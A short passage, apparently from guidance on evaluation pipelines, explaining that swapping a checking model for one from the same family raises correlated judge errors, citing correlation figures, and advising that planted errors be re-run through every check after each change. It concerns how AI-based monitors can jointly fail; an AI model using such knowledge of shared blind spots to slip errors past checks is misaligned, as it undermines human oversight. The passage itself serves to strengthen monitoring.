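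Replacing a checking model can have a similar effect, especially if the new one comes from the same family as another model in the process. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 for two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. Whenever the department changes a model, it should therefore run its planted errors through every check again, including those whose models have not changed, and record which errors more than one check misses.
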